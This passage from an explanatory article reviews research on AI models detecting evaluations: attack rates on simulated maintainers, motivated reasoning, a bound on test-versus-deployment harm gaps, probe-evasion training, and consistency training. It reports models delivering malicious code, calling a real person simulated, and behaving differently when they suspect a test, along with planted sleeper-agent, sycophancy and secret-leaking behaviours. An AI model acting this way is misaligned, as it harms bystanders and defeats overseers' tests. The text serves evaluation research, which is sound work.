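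Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### What an unchanged attack rate can show

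Mythos 5 satisfied the relation at the start of this section, because evidence about whether the target was real or simulated made no visible difference to its conduct. But its conduct was bad throughout, and it violated a different relation, which is that learning an attack would hit a real bystander should make the attack less likely.

The unchanged attack rate doesn't establish that whether the target was real made no difference to Mythos 5. The rate was as high as it could go, and near that ceiling, even a large drop in the tendency to attack barely changes the rate. In the formula used earlier for refusals, suppose this tendency starts 8 units above the threshold at a temperature of 1, and the edits halve this to 4. The attack rate falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%, and there is still about a 64% chance that all 25 runs are attacks.

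Telling the model that the target was real also didn't guarantee that it would keep treating it as real. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their questions after every turn of the runs with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. The new information it received didn't justify this. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen and judged it to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

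The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project's code as evidence in 90% of its answers, but human programmers who use Claude often have such a file. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model they compared. They suggest that this happened because training rewarded reasoning that allowed models to complete tasks. This is plausible, but they could not check it without access to the training data.

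The summary may be part of the explanation, because even after the edits it listed the next steps of the attack in order of priority. Mythos 5 might have continued mainly because it was following that plan, and the explicit prohibition may have worked because it directly contradicted the plan. The researchers could test this by removing the plan and leaving the facts. They could also start from a situation in which the model attacks about half the time, so that a change in either direction would be visible.

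It is equally uncertain whether the gap between how a model answers questions and how it acts marks a regime boundary. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The model could be using two procedures, or it could be making one judgment that has too little influence on its behavior in those tasks, much as the judge models discussed earlier may turn one assessment into conflicting answers. Telling these explanations apart would require measurements inside the network.

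### Newer models that behave better and notice more

The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the responses to its commands were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Wrote that responses were fabricated |
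|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A low attack rate can have several causes. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of context before most runs ended. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked because it had worked out that nothing was real, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

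The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better dispositions or are better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

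If a model behaves differently in runs where it mentions a test, suspicion may not be the cause, because the less realistic scenarios that raise suspicion may also differ in other ways. A paired experiment could take one scenario, remove whatever the model cited as a sign of a test, and check whether the model became less suspicious and whether its behavior changed. Without the check on suspicion, unchanged behavior might only mean that the model still suspected a test.

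### A bound on the difference

How much could a model's conduct differ between tests and ordinary use? Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives an upper limit. Let R be the regime, test or deployment, and Z everything the model has seen in the interaction. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R, and is zero if it reveals nothing. If the harm from an action ranges from 0 to B, the difference Δ in average harm between the two regimes satisfies

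Δ ≤ B√(2 I(Z; R))

The argument is that a model's actions can't carry more information about the regime than the model received, so if it received little, its actions in the two regimes must be similar. The argument also assumes that a given action does the same harm in both regimes. Otherwise a model that always acted identically could still cause more harm in deployment than in a test.

Even a weak cue allows a sizeable difference. Suppose tests and deployment are equally common, and the model can correctly guess which one it is in 60% of the time. The information is then about 0.020 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the limit is 0.20B. A model that misbehaves whenever it guesses "deployment" nearly reaches this limit, because it misbehaves in 60% of real cases and 40% of tests, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the model can identify the regime with certainty, the limit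 rises to 1.18B, which is too large to rule out any difference.

Because the bound concerns what a model could do with the information rather than what it does, Li and colleagues' recognition scores can't be converted into an estimate of misconduct. The theorem is about the interaction history, although the paper's abstract describes it in terms of the model's internal state. It applies to an internal state only if the regime can influence the action through that state alone.

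### Training a model not to notice

Santos-Grueiro then tried to remove information about the regime from inside two open models, Qwen (about 7 billion parameters) and Llama (about 8 billion). A small probe learned to read the regime from the model's last layer, while the model learned to do its task and make the probe fail. The setting α controlled how strongly training worked against the probe.

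The planted regimes were simple. A sycophantic model agreed with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther but not when the user was a scientist. A sleeper agent wrote insecure code in one year but not another. A leaky model revealed a secret when debug mode was on. The table shows how the bad behaviour changed as α rose.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | stopped near α = 1.0 | stopped near 0.375, then returned |
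| Sleeper agent | never stopped | stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned |
| Leaking a secret | stopped near 0.83 | stopped, returned and stopped again |

For sycophancy in Qwen, the transition was sharp, but from about α = 0.5 the probe could no longer detect who was asking. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the model still adapted its answer to that person. (The abstract places the transition at moderate strength, which doesn't match the detailed result.) The information may have survived in a form the small probe couldn't detect, or elsewhere in the network. The probe examined the state at a single position, and later words of an answer can draw on what earlier layers stored about the prompt.

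The sharpness is also weaker evidence than it looks. Santos-Grueiro measured each bad behaviour on one fixed prompt, with no randomness in the model's output. Even a gradual change inside the network would then look abrupt, as it does with refusals at low temperature.

In the Qwen sleeper agent, training had no effect on the insecure code, and the probe decoded the year almost perfectly throughout. In the Llama sleeper agent, the insecure code disappeared for a while, then came back under stronger pressure. A developer who stopped training and tested the model while the insecure code was absent would have reported success.

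### A model that satisfies every relation

A sceptic can object that metamorphic relations are useless against a model that recognises tests. Suppose the model follows procedure g₁ whenever it detects a test and g₂ otherwise. If it detects every test, every relation the tester tries compares g₁ with itself. Even a pair designed to expose the switch fails, because the model detects that the version labelled "real user" is also part of a test. AISI acknowledged this problem after tests in which Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. It said it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

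The objection is sound for a model that never misjudges its situation, but current models make mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal deployment traffic. A model's statement that it is being tested is therefore poor evidence that it is, and not a good reason to dismiss its behavior.

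Realistic pairs can take advantage of these mistakes. Making a real task look like a test is easier than making a test look real, so the tester could take real conversations, with the users' permission, and gradually add signs of testing. The unaltered conversation shows how the model behaved before any test began. This works well for advice and written answers. It is harder for agents, because repeating their actions on real systems could do damage, and requests that tempt a model to misbehave may be rare in ordinary use.

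Researchers can also get round the problem by measuring and changing signals inside the network. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or weakening an internal signal for "this is a test" changed safety-relevant behaviour. Such an experiment doesn't need a convincing story, because the researcher alters the signal directly and keeps the prompt fixed. But it depends on having found the right signal. Heidari and colleagues' direction, for example, might partly represent benchmark format. As with ablation, the researcher also needs to compare the effect with that of an equally strong random change.

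### Training on the relation itself

A developer who finds a violation may want to remove it through training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to respond to a prompt with misleading additions as they would to the plain prompt. One version matched the model's outputs across the two prompts, and another matched its internal activations. Both made models less sycophantic. Developers could apply the same approach to pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue about testing.

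If training succeeds, the violation rate on those pairs will fall, either because the model has stopped using the cue or because it has learned to give matching answers on pairs like the ones it saw while still behaving differently elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues saw a version of the second outcome in their sleeper agents. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to find without removing it.

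Training can also improve test results without visible signs. Heidari and colleagues describe work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored higher on safety benchmarks but never mentioned being tested, so anyone relying on such mentions to detect the problem would have seen only an improvement.

A relation loses much of its value as evidence once a developer has trained the model on it. A tester should hold back whole kinds of cue as well as individual prompts, because the model may have learned the kind of cue as well as the examples. If training used sentences that announce a test, for instance, the held-back relations could vary the date, the file names or the realism of the tools. Two equally bad answers satisfy a consistency relation, so the tester also has to check at least one answer in every pair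 for bad conduct.
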